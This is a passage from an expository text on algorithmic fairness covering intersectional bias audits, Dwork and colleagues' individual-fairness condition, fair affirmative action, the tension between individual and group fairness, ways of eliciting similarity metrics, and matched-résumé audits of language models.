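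Rahul and colleagues propose comparing each combination with the sum of its parts. Their method, ADDIS, fits a regression that gives every value of every attribute its own effect and gives combinations no effect of their own. It then measures the distance between a subgroup's average answers and the regression's prediction. For two attributes that are independent of each other, this distance is

$$\delta = \lVert \bar{y}_{ab} - \bar{y}_a - \bar{y}_b + \bar{y} \rVert$$

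where $\bar{y}_{ab}$ is the average for people with both characteristics, $\bar{y}_a$ and $\bar{y}_b$ are the averages for everyone with each one, and $\bar{y}$ is the average for the whole population. In the example that opened this section, the acceptance rate is zero for Black women and 50% for Black people, women and the population, so $\delta$ is 50 percentage points. Fairness gerrymandering is a pure interaction, because the separate effects of race and sex are zero.

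A method must also distinguish real effects from chance. Audits often shuffle the identities among the test cases and check whether the real result is larger than the shuffled ones. But shuffling removes the separate effects as well as the interaction, so almost any bias will look significant. ADDIS instead keeps the separate effects and randomly reverses the sign of whatever the regression leaves unexplained, which cancels out interactions. It repeats this 2,000 times and flags a subgroup only if its size-adjusted distance is larger than the largest for any subgroup in 95% of the repetitions.

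To test the methods, Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets with separate effects but no interactions, each with 738 subgroups. They then added interactions of known size to see how many each method would find.

| Criterion | What the comparison data keep | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than each attribute alone | Nothing (shuffled identities) | 66.1 | 48% |
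| Worse than each attribute alone | Separate effects | 0.03 | 32% |
| Differs from the sum (ADDIS) | Separate effects | 0.09 | 84% |

The middle row shows that shuffling caused nearly all the false flags. An auditor could avoid them without adopting the additive baseline, but would then miss two-thirds of the real interactions. ADDIS is less reliable for answers on a short scale, such as one to five, because rounding creates small interactions of its own. ADDIS flagged at least one subgroup in 20% of the rounded datasets, compared with its target of 5%.

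Rahul and colleagues then asked 13 open models to rate 10,000 invented Indian people on 82 questionnaire items about personality and mental health. The descriptions varied in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. Of the 738 subgroups, the usual criterion, with shuffled identities, flagged an average of 52 per model (7.1%), and ADDIS flagged 22 (3.0%). Only about nine subgroups per model appeared on both lists, so the usual criterion missed most of the interactions that ADDIS found and flagged many subgroups that ADDIS did not.

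The combination of gender identity and sexual orientation produced the largest interactions in every model. The researchers confirmed this by comparing descriptions that differed only in those two labels. The same technique revealed an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models, which the main test had missed because some of those subgroups were too small. Other results were less stable. Only about half of the flagged subgroups reappeared in a fresh sample, and the direction of some effects depended on how the researchers worded the prompt.

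### Why an additive disadvantage can still be unjust

ADDIS measures whether two attributes interact, and Rahul and colleagues say explicitly that it does not measure harm. In their audit, the models attributed less anxiety to queer transgender people than the two labels predicted separately, which is an interaction but not obviously an injury. A subgroup can also suffer serious harm without any interaction. Suppose an employer has equal numbers of applicants in four subgroups and hires them at these rates:

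| | White | Black | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 42% | 46% |
| Women | 42% | 34% | 38% |
| Both sexes | 46% | 38% | 42% |

Being Black lowers an applicant's chance by eight percentage points, and so does being a woman. The additive prediction for Black women is 38 + 38 − 42, or 34%, which is exactly their rate, so ADDIS would find nothing. The employer also passes the four-fifths guideline for race and for sex, since 38% is 83% of 46%. But Black women's rate is only 68% of white men's. If neither bias has a good justification, Black women are harmed by both, and the fact that the two are independent doesn't reduce the harm. In her article, Crenshaw counts such double discrimination among the harms Black women face, along with discrimination against them specifically as Black women.

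Whether a subgroup's error rate is higher than expected also depends on whether we add or multiply the separate effects. In *Gender Shades*, IBM's error rate was 0.3% for lighter-skinned men, 7.1% for lighter-skinned women, and 12% for darker-skinned men. Adding the two increases, 6.8 and 11.7 points, to the 0.3% predicts 18.8% for darker-skinned women, far below their actual rate of 34.7%. If we multiply instead, the rate for lighter-skinned women is about 24 times that for lighter-skinned men, and applying that ratio to the 12% for darker-skinned men predicts an impossible 284%. By that standard, darker-skinned women did better than expected. For Face++, the actual rate of 34.5% was far higher than predicted by either adding (5.9%) or multiplying (5.3%).

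The gap between a subgroup and the best-treated subgroup is therefore a better guide to harm than the interaction, but the interaction is more useful for deciding what to fix. The employer in the table could remove Black women's entire disadvantage by closing its race gap and its sex gap separately. The lender that approved no Black women already had no race gap or sex gap, so it would have to correct how it treats the combination of race and sex. ADDIS currently checks only pairs of attributes. It would not flag the system that rejected every Black woman over 40, because every subgroup defined by two attributes has an acceptance rate of exactly 50%.

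## Requiring that similar people be treated similarly

Even when an auditor tests ever finer combinations of attributes, the tests compare group averages, so a system can still mistreat people within the smallest group tested. *Individual fairness* instead requires a decision-maker to treat any two people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand. Dwork and colleagues proposed it to remedy the failings of demographic parity and expressed it as a mathematical condition that a computer can enforce.

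### The Lipschitz condition

The condition relies on a *similarity metric*, a function $d(x,y)$ that states how different two people are for a given task. A distance of 0 means no relevant difference, and 1 means a difference large enough to justify opposite treatment. The system, $M$, gives each person a probability of each outcome, such as a 70% chance of a loan, and then draws the outcome at random. For every pair of people $x$ and $y$, it must satisfy

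$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y)$$

Mathematicians call this a *Lipschitz condition*. $D$ is the distance between the two people's probabilities, calculated in the same way as Meta's variance, by adding up the differences for all the outcomes and halving the total. For a yes-or-no decision, $D$ is the difference between the two people's chances of acceptance. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other must have a chance between 60% and 80%.

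Dwork and colleagues also offer a version of $D$ based on the ratio between two probabilities, which is stricter about rare outcomes. Chances of 0.1% and 1.1% are one percentage point apart, but the second is 11 times the first.

The decisions have to be random because a fixed cut-off treats nearly identical people in opposite ways. If a lender requires a credit score of 650, an applicant with 649 is always rejected and one with 650 is always approved. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that when scores vary continuously, a fixed threshold would violate even a condition that let treatment differ by a million times the distance between two people. The lender can solve this problem by drawing its cut-off uniformly at random between 600 and 700. Each extra point of credit score in that range then adds one percentage point to an applicant's chance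 of approval, so these two applicants have chances of 49% and 50%.

Many people would object to a lottery for loans. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) point out in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that the same person could get different answers on different days, and a dishonest applicant could keep applying until approved. Separate draws can also give similar people different answers. If two applicants each have a 50% chance of approval and the lender tosses a coin for each, they get different answers half the time.

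Their simplest solution is to draw one random number between 0 and 1, use it for every applicant, and accept those whose chance of acceptance is at least that high. Applicants with chances of 49% and 50% then get different answers only 1% of the time, and applying again doesn't change the answer. Wu and colleagues prove that no other method preserves similar treatment better. However, this method makes the number of people accepted less predictable. If everyone has a 50% chance, for example, the lender accepts either all of them or none.

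### The fairness linear program

Many systems satisfy the condition, including one that gives everyone the same chance, so Dwork and colleagues let the decision-maker choose among them. The decision-maker states how much it would gain or lose from each outcome for each person. *Linear programming*, a standard method for finding the best solution within a set of limits, is then used to find the outcome probabilities for each person that minimise the decision-maker's expected loss without breaking the condition for any pair. A thousand applicants form 499,500 pairs, which a computer can handle. Extending the solution to people who apply later is a separate problem.

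Suppose a lender has three applicants. The metric puts $x$ and $y$ 0.1 apart, $y$ and $z$ 0.3 apart, and $x$ and $z$ 0.4 apart. Accepting $x$ or $y$ is worth 1 each, and accepting $z$ costs 3. With no fairness condition, the lender would accept $x$ and $y$, refuse $z$, and gain 2. Under the condition, the chance for $x$ can exceed the chance for $z$ by at most 0.4, and the chance for $y$ can exceed it by at most 0.3. Writing $p$ for each person's chance, the lender's expected gain is

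$$p_x + p_y - 3p_z \le (p_z + 0.4) + (p_z + 0.3) - 3p_z = 0.7 - p_z$$

The best choice is therefore $p_z = 0$, with $p_x = 0.4$ and $p_y = 0.3$. The lender's expected gain falls from 2 to 0.7, a loss of 65%.

The requirement also hurts applicants $x$ and $y$. The lender would otherwise accept both, but it now refuses them 60% and 70% of the time because they resemble someone it wants to avoid. If the loss from accepting $z$ were only 1.5, the best chances of acceptance for $x$, $y$ and $z$ would be 100%, 90% and 60%. Most of the burden would then shift to the lender, which would accept a bad risk 60% of the time.

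The condition adds a lot to the lender's loss here because replacing $y$ with $z$ makes the lender worse off by 4, although the metric puts the two only 0.3 apart. If the metric put $z$ at a distance of 1 from the others, the condition would add nothing to the loss. The metric may leave out something that makes $z$ a bad risk, or the lender may want to avoid $z$ for a reason that has nothing to do with lending, and the program contains no information that would distinguish the two cases.

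Dwork and colleagues designed the program for decision-makers they don't trust. They cite a 2010 newspaper report that Capital One decided which credit cards to show website visitors based on a tracking company's 66 categories, such as "White Picket Fences". In their scheme, the tracking company would hold the data and run the program, and Capital One would only state its preferences. If the tracking company's assignment of people to categories satisfies the condition, and Capital One uses only those categories, its decisions will satisfy the condition too, because processing the categories can't move two people's probabilities further apart.

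This guarantee applies to the probabilities of outcomes, not to scores. If a developer gave similar people similar scores and then applied a cut-off of 50%, applicants with scores of 49% and 51% would get opposite decisions every time.

### Awareness and blindness

The "awareness" in the title *Fairness Through Awareness* refers to knowledge of who is similar to whom, which the metric supplies. The alternative, *fairness through blindness*, deletes protected attributes. It fails partly because other data reveal those attributes. It can also make decisions worse, as it did for the employer that hired economists from both groups without noticing that the minority's strongest students had become engineers.

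A metric can use group membership to correct such mistakes, in this case by putting the minority's engineers close to the majority's economists. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) gives the example of two candidates with the same exam score, one of whom took the exam in a second language. A metric that accounts for language could treat that candidate as better qualified.

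The metric can also use information that the system never receives. An auditor could use medical records to decide which patients are similar, then check how a model that is given only insurance claims treats them.

Dwork and colleagues want the metric to be public, because a lender that wrote its own in private could avoid any constraint by declaring that the people it dislikes are different from everyone else. The researchers expect that a regulator would usually impose the metric or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and that anyone could criticise it and suggest changes. They concede that it will probably be only "society's current best approximation to the truth". Producing even that is difficult, as a separate section explains.

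Companies could still pursue different aims under a public metric. Two advertisers could use the same measure of creditworthiness, one to find people with good credit and the other to find people with bad credit. Companies would also benefit from knowing in advance what the regulator considers fair.

### What the condition blocks

The lender that built a bad record for the second group approved 83% of the first group's reliable applicants and none of the second group's. If the metric puts all reliable applicants within 0.1 of each other, those in the second group must have at least a 73% chance of a loan. This rules out both the lender's scheme and choosing half of the second group at random.

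Other ways of passing demographic parity unfairly are also impossible if the metric puts the right people close together:

| Practice | People who must be close together |
|---|---|
| Picking a group's worst applicants, or picking at random | Strong applicants in both groups |
| Hiring economists from a minority whose best students are engineers | Minority engineers and majority economists |
| Advertising to one group's likely buyers and the other's unlikely buyers | Likely buyers in both groups |
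| Singling out people with AIDS | People with AIDS and people without it |
| Refusing one outstanding applicant as a token | That applicant and other outstanding applicants |
| Rejecting every Black woman | Black women and equally qualified people of other races or the other sex |

This condition applies to every pair of people, so it protects even a subgroup of one, whereas demographic parity gives little protection to small subgroups. It would also have stopped the redlining bank, whose scores were calibrated, if the metric depended on individual risk. The bank refused people with a 5% risk in one district and accepted people with the same risk in another, and the distance between those people would have been zero.

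But a bad metric can do harm. If it ignores the difference between the two cultures and treats all economists as similar, an employer that hires the majority's economists must also hire the minority's, so the condition enforces the metric's mistake. Dwork and colleagues leave open how well the condition can hide sensitive facts, such as who has AIDS.

The condition also limits only how far apart two people's chances can be, not who has the better chance. A system that rejects everyone satisfies it. Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, describes a more targeted abuse called *folding*. Suppose an employer starts with chances that satisfy the condition and changes them like this:

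| Original chance | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New chance** | 50% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 60% |

The new chances also satisfy the condition, because no two people's chances are further apart than before. But between 60% and 80%, the order of candidates is reversed. If most people in that range belong to one group, the employer now favours that group's weaker candidates over its stronger ones, which recreates the self-fulfilling prophecy.

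Folding also harms people outside the targeted group, because the employer has to make the same change for both groups. Everyone who started above 80% loses 40 percentage points. Räz accepts that whether folding is worthwhile for the employer depends on how the groups are distributed and how much the employer minds hurting other people. It can be worthwhile even if both groups are equally common in the reversed range, as long as the employer cares more about harming one group than about sparing the other. An auditor can detect folding by checking whether better-qualified people ever have lower chances, and some other manipulations of this kind would show up in an ordinary parity test.

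### When individual fairness produces parity

Whether similar treatment of individuals leads to similar results for groups depends on how similar the groups are. Dwork and colleagues measure this with the *earthmover distance*. Imagine each group as a pile of earth, with more earth wherever the group has more people. The earthmover distance between groups $S$ and $T$, written $d_{\text{EM}}(S,T)$, is the least work it takes to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the share of earth moved multiplied by how far it travels. If no two people are more than 1 apart, then among all systems that satisfy the Lipschitz condition,

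$$\text{largest possible gap in acceptance rates} = d_{\text{EM}}(S,T)$$

The earthmover distance is the average distance within a pair when the members of one group are matched with members of the other to make that average as small as possible. The chances of two people in a pair differ by at most the distance between them, so the groups' average chances differ by at most the earthmover distance. The proof that some system reaches this limit uses linear programming. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) shows that when the earthmover distance is small, the condition also helps keep a model about equally accurate for both groups.

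Dwork and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with a minority that makes up a tenth of the population. The metric divides everyone into two clusters, roughly by credit score:

| | Low cluster | High cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Minority (100 people) | 90 | 10 |
| Majority (900 people) | 90 | 810 |

Suppose the distance between two people is 0 if they are in the same cluster and 1 if they are in different clusters. Making the minority's distribution across the clusters match the majority's means moving 80% of the minority from the low cluster to the high one, so the earthmover distance is 0.8. A lender could advertise a loan on good terms to everyone in the high cluster and one on worse terms to everyone in the low cluster. The advertisement for the better loan would reach 90% of the majority and 10% of the minority, a gap of 80 percentage points. If the clusters were only 0.5 apart, the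 gap could be at most 40 points.

Even if the clusters reflect people's ability to repay, a lender that wants no minority customers can replace the low cluster's advertisement with an openly hostile message. The message drives away 90 of the 100 minority members and only 90 of the 900 majority members. The condition doesn't prevent this, because the lender treats everyone in the low cluster the same way.

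Simply adding a parity requirement would leave the lender with no useful choices. If the chance of seeing the better advertisement is $a$ in the low cluster and $b$ in the high cluster, parity requires

$$0.9a + 0.1b = 0.1a + 0.9b$$

which is true only if $a = b$. The lender would have to give everyone the same chance, regardless of credit score.

### Fair affirmative action

To restore parity without treating everyone identically, Dwork and colleagues drop part of the Lipschitz condition. They still require similar treatment for similar people within the minority and within the majority, but not for similar people in different groups. They call the result *fair affirmative action*. One reason to drop the requirement across groups is that comparisons between groups may be less reliable than comparisons within them.

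The method first matches each minority member with one or more majority members, called counterparts. The matching must cover the majority evenly, keep the total distance as small as possible, and give similar minority members similar counterparts. The fairness linear program then runs on the majority alone, with a loss function that also counts what the decision-maker gains or loses on the minority members matched to each person. Finally, each minority member receives the same chances as their counterparts.

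In the two-cluster example, the ten minority members in the high cluster have counterparts in the high cluster. The 90 in the low cluster must cover the rest of the majority, so each of them has a counterpart in the high cluster with a probability of eight-ninths and one in the low cluster with a probability of one-ninth. Suppose the lender still shows the better advertisement to the majority's high cluster:

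| Chance of seeing the better advertisement | Low cluster | High cluster | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 88.9% | 100% | 90% |
| Majority | 0% | 100% | 90% |

The lender now satisfies parity, and a hostile message to those who don't see the better advertisement would drive away 10% of each group. This arrangement disadvantages the 90 majority members in the low cluster, who never see the better advertisement even though they are identical under the metric to minority members who usually do. Dwork and colleagues prove that the average violation of the similar-treatment requirement can't exceed the average distance between minority members and their counterparts, which is 0.8 here.

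Minimising that distance also gives some protection against the self-fulfilling prophecy, because the strongest minority members tend to have strong counterparts. If the lender knows little about the minority or has discriminated against it before, the program can leave out the lender's preferences about minority members. Dwork and colleagues leave overlapping protected groups for future work, so the method has no rule for treating Black women if both women and Black people are entitled to parity.

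They also suggest changing the metric instead of relaxing the condition. A regulator could look for the smallest change that brings the two groups close together, so that the strongest members of the minority count as similar to the strongest members of the majority. The justification would be that the original metric misses potential that people had no chance to develop. Some college admissions offices did something like this by adding points to disadvantaged students' SAT scores. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so American universities can no longer add points on the basis of race.

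### When the two kinds of fairness are incompatible

Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, give a simple argument that the conflict is general. Suppose a developer starts with a model whose predictions differ between groups and adjusts them as little as possible to achieve parity. The adjustment has to depend on group membership, so some people with identical features and identical original predictions will get different results. This violates any Lipschitz condition, because the distance between those people is zero and the condition therefore allows no difference in their results.

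Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, work out how far the conflict extends. They consider only the most accurate way of achieving parity, since a lottery that ignores qualifications would trivially satisfy both requirements. In their example, a college predicts students' grades and achieves parity by matching the man and the woman at each percentile of predicted grades within their own sex, then giving both the average of their two predictions.

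Suppose the women's predictions are 0.2 grade points higher than the men's at every percentile. The college lowers each woman's prediction by 0.1 and raises each man's by 0.1. A man and a woman who both had a prediction of 3.1 now have 3.2 and 3.0. Closing only half the gap would still leave them 0.1 apart. Xu and Strohmer prove that if each prediction could occur in either group, any such correction, full or partial, breaks the Lipschitz condition unless the predictions already satisfied parity. Adding the same random noise to everyone's result doesn't prevent this.

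Parity can be compatible with a looser standard, which requires only that people who start within some distance $\varepsilon$ of each other end up within a larger distance $\delta$. In the example, the correction moves each prediction by 0.1, so two people can end up at most 0.2 further apart than they started. The college can therefore reach full parity if $\delta$ is at least $\varepsilon + 0.2$. If $\delta$ is only $\varepsilon + 0.1$, it can close half of the gap. An auditor could use this calculation to find how much unequal treatment of similar people a given reduction in the group gap would require.

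Xu and Strohmer describe the conflict as one between two ideas of similarity. Accuracy-optimal parity treats people similarly if they have similar positions within their own group, while individual fairness does so if they have similar positions in the whole population.

Experiments suggest that the conflict is worse when groups differ more. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes a test on an income dataset in which correcting for group disparities reduced individual fairness more when the earthmover distance between the groups was larger.

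Zuo and Khalili report a more encouraging result. They simulated 5,000 applicants from credit-score distributions for Black and white Americans and used a linear program to search for the best random thresholds. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate and runs from 0 to 1. The largest difference in treatment per unit of distance fell from 4.4 to 0.1, while the F1 score fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. But parity did not improve, since the gap in approval rates stayed at about 35 percentage points.

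When they also required approximate parity, the gap fell to 5 points and the F1 score to 0.76, and the program still met its individual-fairness limit. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the two requirements are compatible, because race was one of the features used to measure distance. With race coded as 0 or 1, a Black applicant and a white applicant with the same credit score are a full unit apart, and the limit allowed completely opposite treatment at that distance. The program therefore protected similar people only within each race, much like fair affirmative action.

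### Whether the conflict is real

Binns argues that the real disagreement is about why groups differ, and that either group or individual fairness can reflect either view. Suppose a college concludes that hardships lower one group's SAT scores by an average of 100 points. It could require demographic parity, or adopt a similarity metric that treats a score of 1500 in that group as equivalent to 1600 in the other. If it concludes instead that personal choices explain the difference, it could use unadjusted scores in the metric or test for calibration.

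| Why the groups differ | Individual fairness | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Unadjusted metric | Equal calibration |
| Unjust social structures | Metric adjusted by group | Demographic parity |

On this view, conflict arises only when someone combines measures from different rows. Binns also imagines a bank whose clerks gave men more time to repay before recording a payment as late. The bank could correct for this by adjusting women's records in the metric or by changing its data to achieve parity. Either way, a man who complains that he lost a loan to a woman with a worse record is assuming that their records are comparable. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) takes a related approach, in which developers transform their data to represent a world where the protected attribute has no unjust effects. In that world, parity and individual fairness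 no longer conflict.

Binns also rejects the idea that individual fairness is superior because it treats people as individuals. A system that uses a metric still treats everyone with the same recorded features alike, so it generalises from other people's cases just as a group rule does. Someone with unusual circumstances may need a person to review their case.

The argument shows that nobody has to choose between caring about groups and caring about individuals, but the measures in each row still aren't interchangeable. The redlining bank's scores were calibrated, but an unadjusted metric would have exposed its unequal treatment of people with the same risk. Demographic parity matches an adjusted metric only if injustice explains the whole difference between the groups. If the gap in SAT scores is 150 points and the college attributes 100 of them to hardship, the groups are still 50 points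 apart after the adjustment, and parity could require the college to treat applicants differently even when they are equally qualified by its own metric.

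## Choosing the similarity measure, and what it cannot settle

The same decision can pass a fairness test under an unadjusted metric and fail it under an adjusted one. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, compares a white college applicant with an SAT score of 1400 and a Black applicant with 1250. Suppose a college gives them an 80% and a 50% chance of admission. One metric divides the difference in their scores by 500, which puts them 0.3 apart. Another first adds 140 points to Black applicants' scores, on the view that test bias and unequal access to coaching lower them by that much, which puts the two applicants 0.02 apart. Individual fairness requires the difference in their chances of admission, 0.3, to be no larger than the distance between them, so the decision passes under the first metric and fails under the second.

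| Metric | Distance between the applicants | Lowest chance the Black applicant may have | Verdict on the college |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.30 | 50% | Passes |
| Adjusted scores | 0.02 | 78% | Fails |

If the test is biased, the raw-score metric treats the bias as a relevant difference, so the college may act on it. The college doesn't have to, since giving both applicants an 80% chance satisfies either metric.

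### Asking an expert who is similar

Dwork and colleagues mention one possible starting point for a metric, a cardiology system that finds patients similar to the one a doctor is treating. Fleisher doubts that a diagnostic tool would include the moral judgments that fairness requires.

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, proposes asking a *fairness arbiter*, an honest expert without explicit biases who can recognise similar people but doesn't have to explain how. Few people can say that two applicants are 0.37 apart, so most of the questions ask only which of two people is more like a third. The developer picks a reference person, $r$, and uses these comparisons to rank everyone by distance from $r$. The arbiter then gives numerical distances at a few points in the ranking, and the developer fills in the rest. The estimated distance between any two people is

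$$d_r(x,y) = |d(r,x) - d(r,y)|$$

If $x$ is 0.2 from the reference person $r$ and $y$ is 0.5 from $r$, the estimated distance between $x$ and $y$ is 0.3. The true distance can't be smaller, because then going from $r$ to $y through $x$ would be shorter than going directly. Apart from a small rounding error, the estimate therefore never exceeds the true distance, so any system that satisfies the Lipschitz condition under the estimate also satisfies it under the arbiter's true metric.

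However, the estimate can be far too low. Two people who are both 0.4 from $r$ get an estimated distance of zero, though they could be as much as 0.8 apart. Ilvento therefore repeats the process with several reference people and uses the largest estimate for each pair.

Asking about every pair of 1,000 applicants would take 499,500 numerical answers. The method instead ranks them using roughly 10,000 comparisons per reference person, and for a given precision, the number of numerical questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of applicants. But the main version assumes a single arbiter, or arbiters who all agree, whose answers are consistent and never change. A looser version allows limited numerical errors and lets arbiters call some comparisons too close to decide.

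Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use only comparisons and expect experts to make mistakes. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two squared distances an expert is comparing, the expert picks the closer person with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

An expert is right 73% of the time when $\Delta=1$ and 95% when $\Delta=3$. The method searches for the weights on people's features that best explain all the answers. In tests on simulated and real datasets, models trained with the learned metric were almost exactly as fair under the true metric, with differences below 1%.

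Those tests used simulated experts. For 120 simulated people, the researchers included half of all possible comparisons, or more than 400,000 answers. They generated the answers from a true metric, so the results can't show that real experts have a consistent metric to learn.

### Asking which pairs deserve equal treatment

*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) replaces distances with judgments about pairs of people. For each pair, a judge can require equal treatment, require that one person do at least as well as the other, or require nothing. Judges may contradict one another. An algorithm then finds the most accurate model that keeps violations of these requirements below a chosen limit. With enough data, the model's accuracy and average violation will be similar for new people, but a low average doesn't rule out violations for particular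 pairs.

They tried this with 43 undergraduates and data on 5,829 defendants from Broward County. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants, with their age, sex, race, charge and criminal record but not whether police arrested them again. The students marked 1,432 of the 2,150 pairs as deserving equal treatment, and the researchers trained a separate model on each student's choices.

Without any fairness requirement, the best model was wrong 32% of the time. Some students' requirements conflicted with the data so much that the model could satisfy them better only by mixing in more random predictions. The number of pairs a student marked explained only part of the difference in error rates. Even among students who marked about 16 pairs, error rates varied by nearly eight percentage points when the model could treat a marked pair up to 30 points differently. If a developer relied on one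 judge, the model would therefore depend heavily on who that judge was. Jung and colleagues caution that the students had no stake in the system and that a real application should ask people who do, such as prison inmates.

Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, asked 234 Americans about 14 pairs of Maryland defendants. The defendants in each pair had very similar criminal records, but a model had labelled one low-risk and the other high-risk. Some participants saw only the criminal records, while others also saw race, sex or age.

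| What participants saw | Different labels rated "fair" |
|---|---|
| Criminal record only | 54.0% |
| Criminal record and race | 55.9% |
| Criminal record and sex | 54.2% |
| Criminal record and age | 58.5% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues still conclude that a metric should include age and sex but not race, relying partly on legal arguments and participants' written comments. Only 13 of the comments they analysed mentioned race. The 54% in the first row is more informative. Nguyen and colleagues count a "fair" rating as evidence that the metric wrongly classed the two defendants as similar, so by their own standard, a metric based only on criminal records failed more than half the time.

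### Learning from complaints and examples

A judge may find it easier to spot unfair decisions than to state requirements in advance. In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (2018), Gillen and colleagues study a system that makes decisions in many rounds. After each round, a judge points out pairs of people the system treated unfairly, without saying how similar they are. The system learns to perform nearly as well as the best fair policy, provided the judge's complaints exactly match a metric with a simple mathematical form. In *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020), Bechavod, Jung and Wu remove the need for the judge's views to fit any distance metric. Both methods learn from violations, so some people must suffer unfair decisions first.

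*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) describes how to learn a similarity metric from examples. A developer supplies groups of people whom someone has judged comparable, or creates artificial examples, such as copies of a résumé with different names. The metric gives little weight to whatever varies among comparable people. This requires less work from experts, but the metric can correct only for differences that appear in the examples. If the copies vary only in the applicant's name, the metric may still treat attendance at a women's college as relevant.

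### Testing language models on matched people

An auditor may not need a full metric. Almost any reasonable metric for hiring would put two résumés at a distance of zero if they differ only in the applicant's name, so the auditor can check whether a system treats such résumés alike. Economists used this method long before language models existed. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that employers in Boston and Chicago called back applicants with typically white names 50% more often than applicants with typically Black names.

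*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models, from GPT-3.5 to recent frontier models, on 24,024 pairs of résumés each. Only one model favoured typically white names, and it also favoured men's names. Models that favoured typically Black names tended to favour women's names. An auditor who looked only for the pattern from 2004 would therefore miss discrimination in the other direction.

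Even with matched pairs, the overall racial gap is an average, so differences in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a model rejects only the Black applicant in 10% of pairs and only the white applicant in another 10%. The gap is zero, yet the model has treated equally qualified people differently in a fifth of the pairs. An auditor should report both the average gap and how often decisions differ within pairs.

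Some of these differences come from the test itself. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit of hiring, lending and triage in which ties and the model's preference for options in one position had effects about as large as those of demographics. Auditors can measure these effects by presenting each pair in both orders and by including pairs of identical résumés.

Developers can also get distances automatically. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025) compares medical exam questions using *text embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and shows a language model similar questions together so that it answers them consistently. Embeddings can supply a distance between any two résumés with almost no effort. But nobody chose those distances as judgments about fairness, and equally good résumés could be far apart because the applicants write differently.

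### Conditions that carry over to new people

Even with a perfect metric, a developer can check only the people in a sample, and a model that treats every pair in the sample fairly may not do so for future applicants. Rothblum and Yona show in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (2018) that insisting on the exact condition can also make it computationally infeasible to train a model, even for simple tasks. They propose *approximate metric fairness*, which allows a few violations. If $M(x)$ is a person's chance of acceptance, then for two people drawn at random,

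$$P\bigl(|M(x)-M(y)| > d(x,y)+\gamma\bigr) \le \alpha$$

Here $\gamma$ is a small amount of extra leeway and $\alpha$ is the share of pairs that may exceed it. This condition does carry over from a large enough sample to the population, and Rothblum and Yona give efficient training methods for some simple kinds of model.

The condition gives small subgroups little protection. Suppose $\alpha$ is 2%, and a lender refuses everyone in a subgroup that makes up 1% of applicants while approving equally reliable people outside it. The lender passes, because 1.98% of random pairs ($2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99$) contain one person from the subgroup and one from outside.

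*Metric multifairness*, which Kim, Reingold and Rothblum propose in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), protects such subgroups if the developer includes them. It requires that for every set of pairs $C$ in a large collection,

$$\text{average of } |M(x)-M(y)| \text{ over } C \;\le\; \text{average of } d(x,y) \text{ over } C + \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a small allowance for error. One set might pair every young Black woman with every older white man. The developer needs distances only for a random sample of pairs, but no limited sample can check every possible set. The collection therefore contains only sets that a computer can identify efficiently, such as those defined by a few features or a short decision tree. Multicalibration, the subject of a later section, limits its subgroups in a similar way.

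Because the condition applies to averages, it can fail to protect individuals. Suppose ten applicants from one district are each 0.1 away from ten applicants in another. The lender gives everyone in the second district a 90% chance of a loan. In the first, it gives nine applicants a 90% chance and the tenth no chance. The average difference in treatment is 9 percentage points, which is within the limit, even though the tenth applicant's chance is 90 points lower than that of similar people. The condition would protect that applicant only if the collection included a set that singled them out.

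### Objections to similar treatment as a definition

Fleisher argues that treating similar people similarly is one useful test of fairness, not its definition. A court that adds the same arbitrary amount to every defendant's risk score still passes that test, as does the system that rejects everyone.

A defender could reply that such a court is unjust but not unfair. Jung and colleagues draw this distinction using a remark attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, whom police hit during protests at Columbia University in the 1960s. He reportedly said they had treated him unjustly but not unfairly, because they did the same to everyone else. Fleisher answers that defendants could reasonably call the higher scores unfair, and that a narrower meaning of "fair" would make individual fairness less useful for ethics. Whichever word is right, an auditor needs another test, such as a calibration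 test, to detect the problem.

Fleisher also worries that judges will pass their biases on to the metric. Averaging the answers of 1,000 judges removes most random errors, but if each judge overstates the distance between Black and white applicants by 0.1, the average will also be 0.1 too high. The metric would then permit an extra gap of ten percentage points between equally qualified people. Fleisher suggests running group tests too, since they can reveal a bias that appears only in the totals. These tests could miss the judges' bias if it affects a subgroup that nobody tests.

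A deeper objection is that someone must decide what is fair before defining the metric. Fleisher imagines a university that wants to admit students who will succeed, but racism on campus and in the job market makes Black students less likely to succeed. A metric based on predicted success would count race as a relevant difference. Another university counts race to correct for bias in the SAT. Both universities can satisfy the Lipschitz condition under their own metrics, and we can't determine which is right from the idea of similarity alone.

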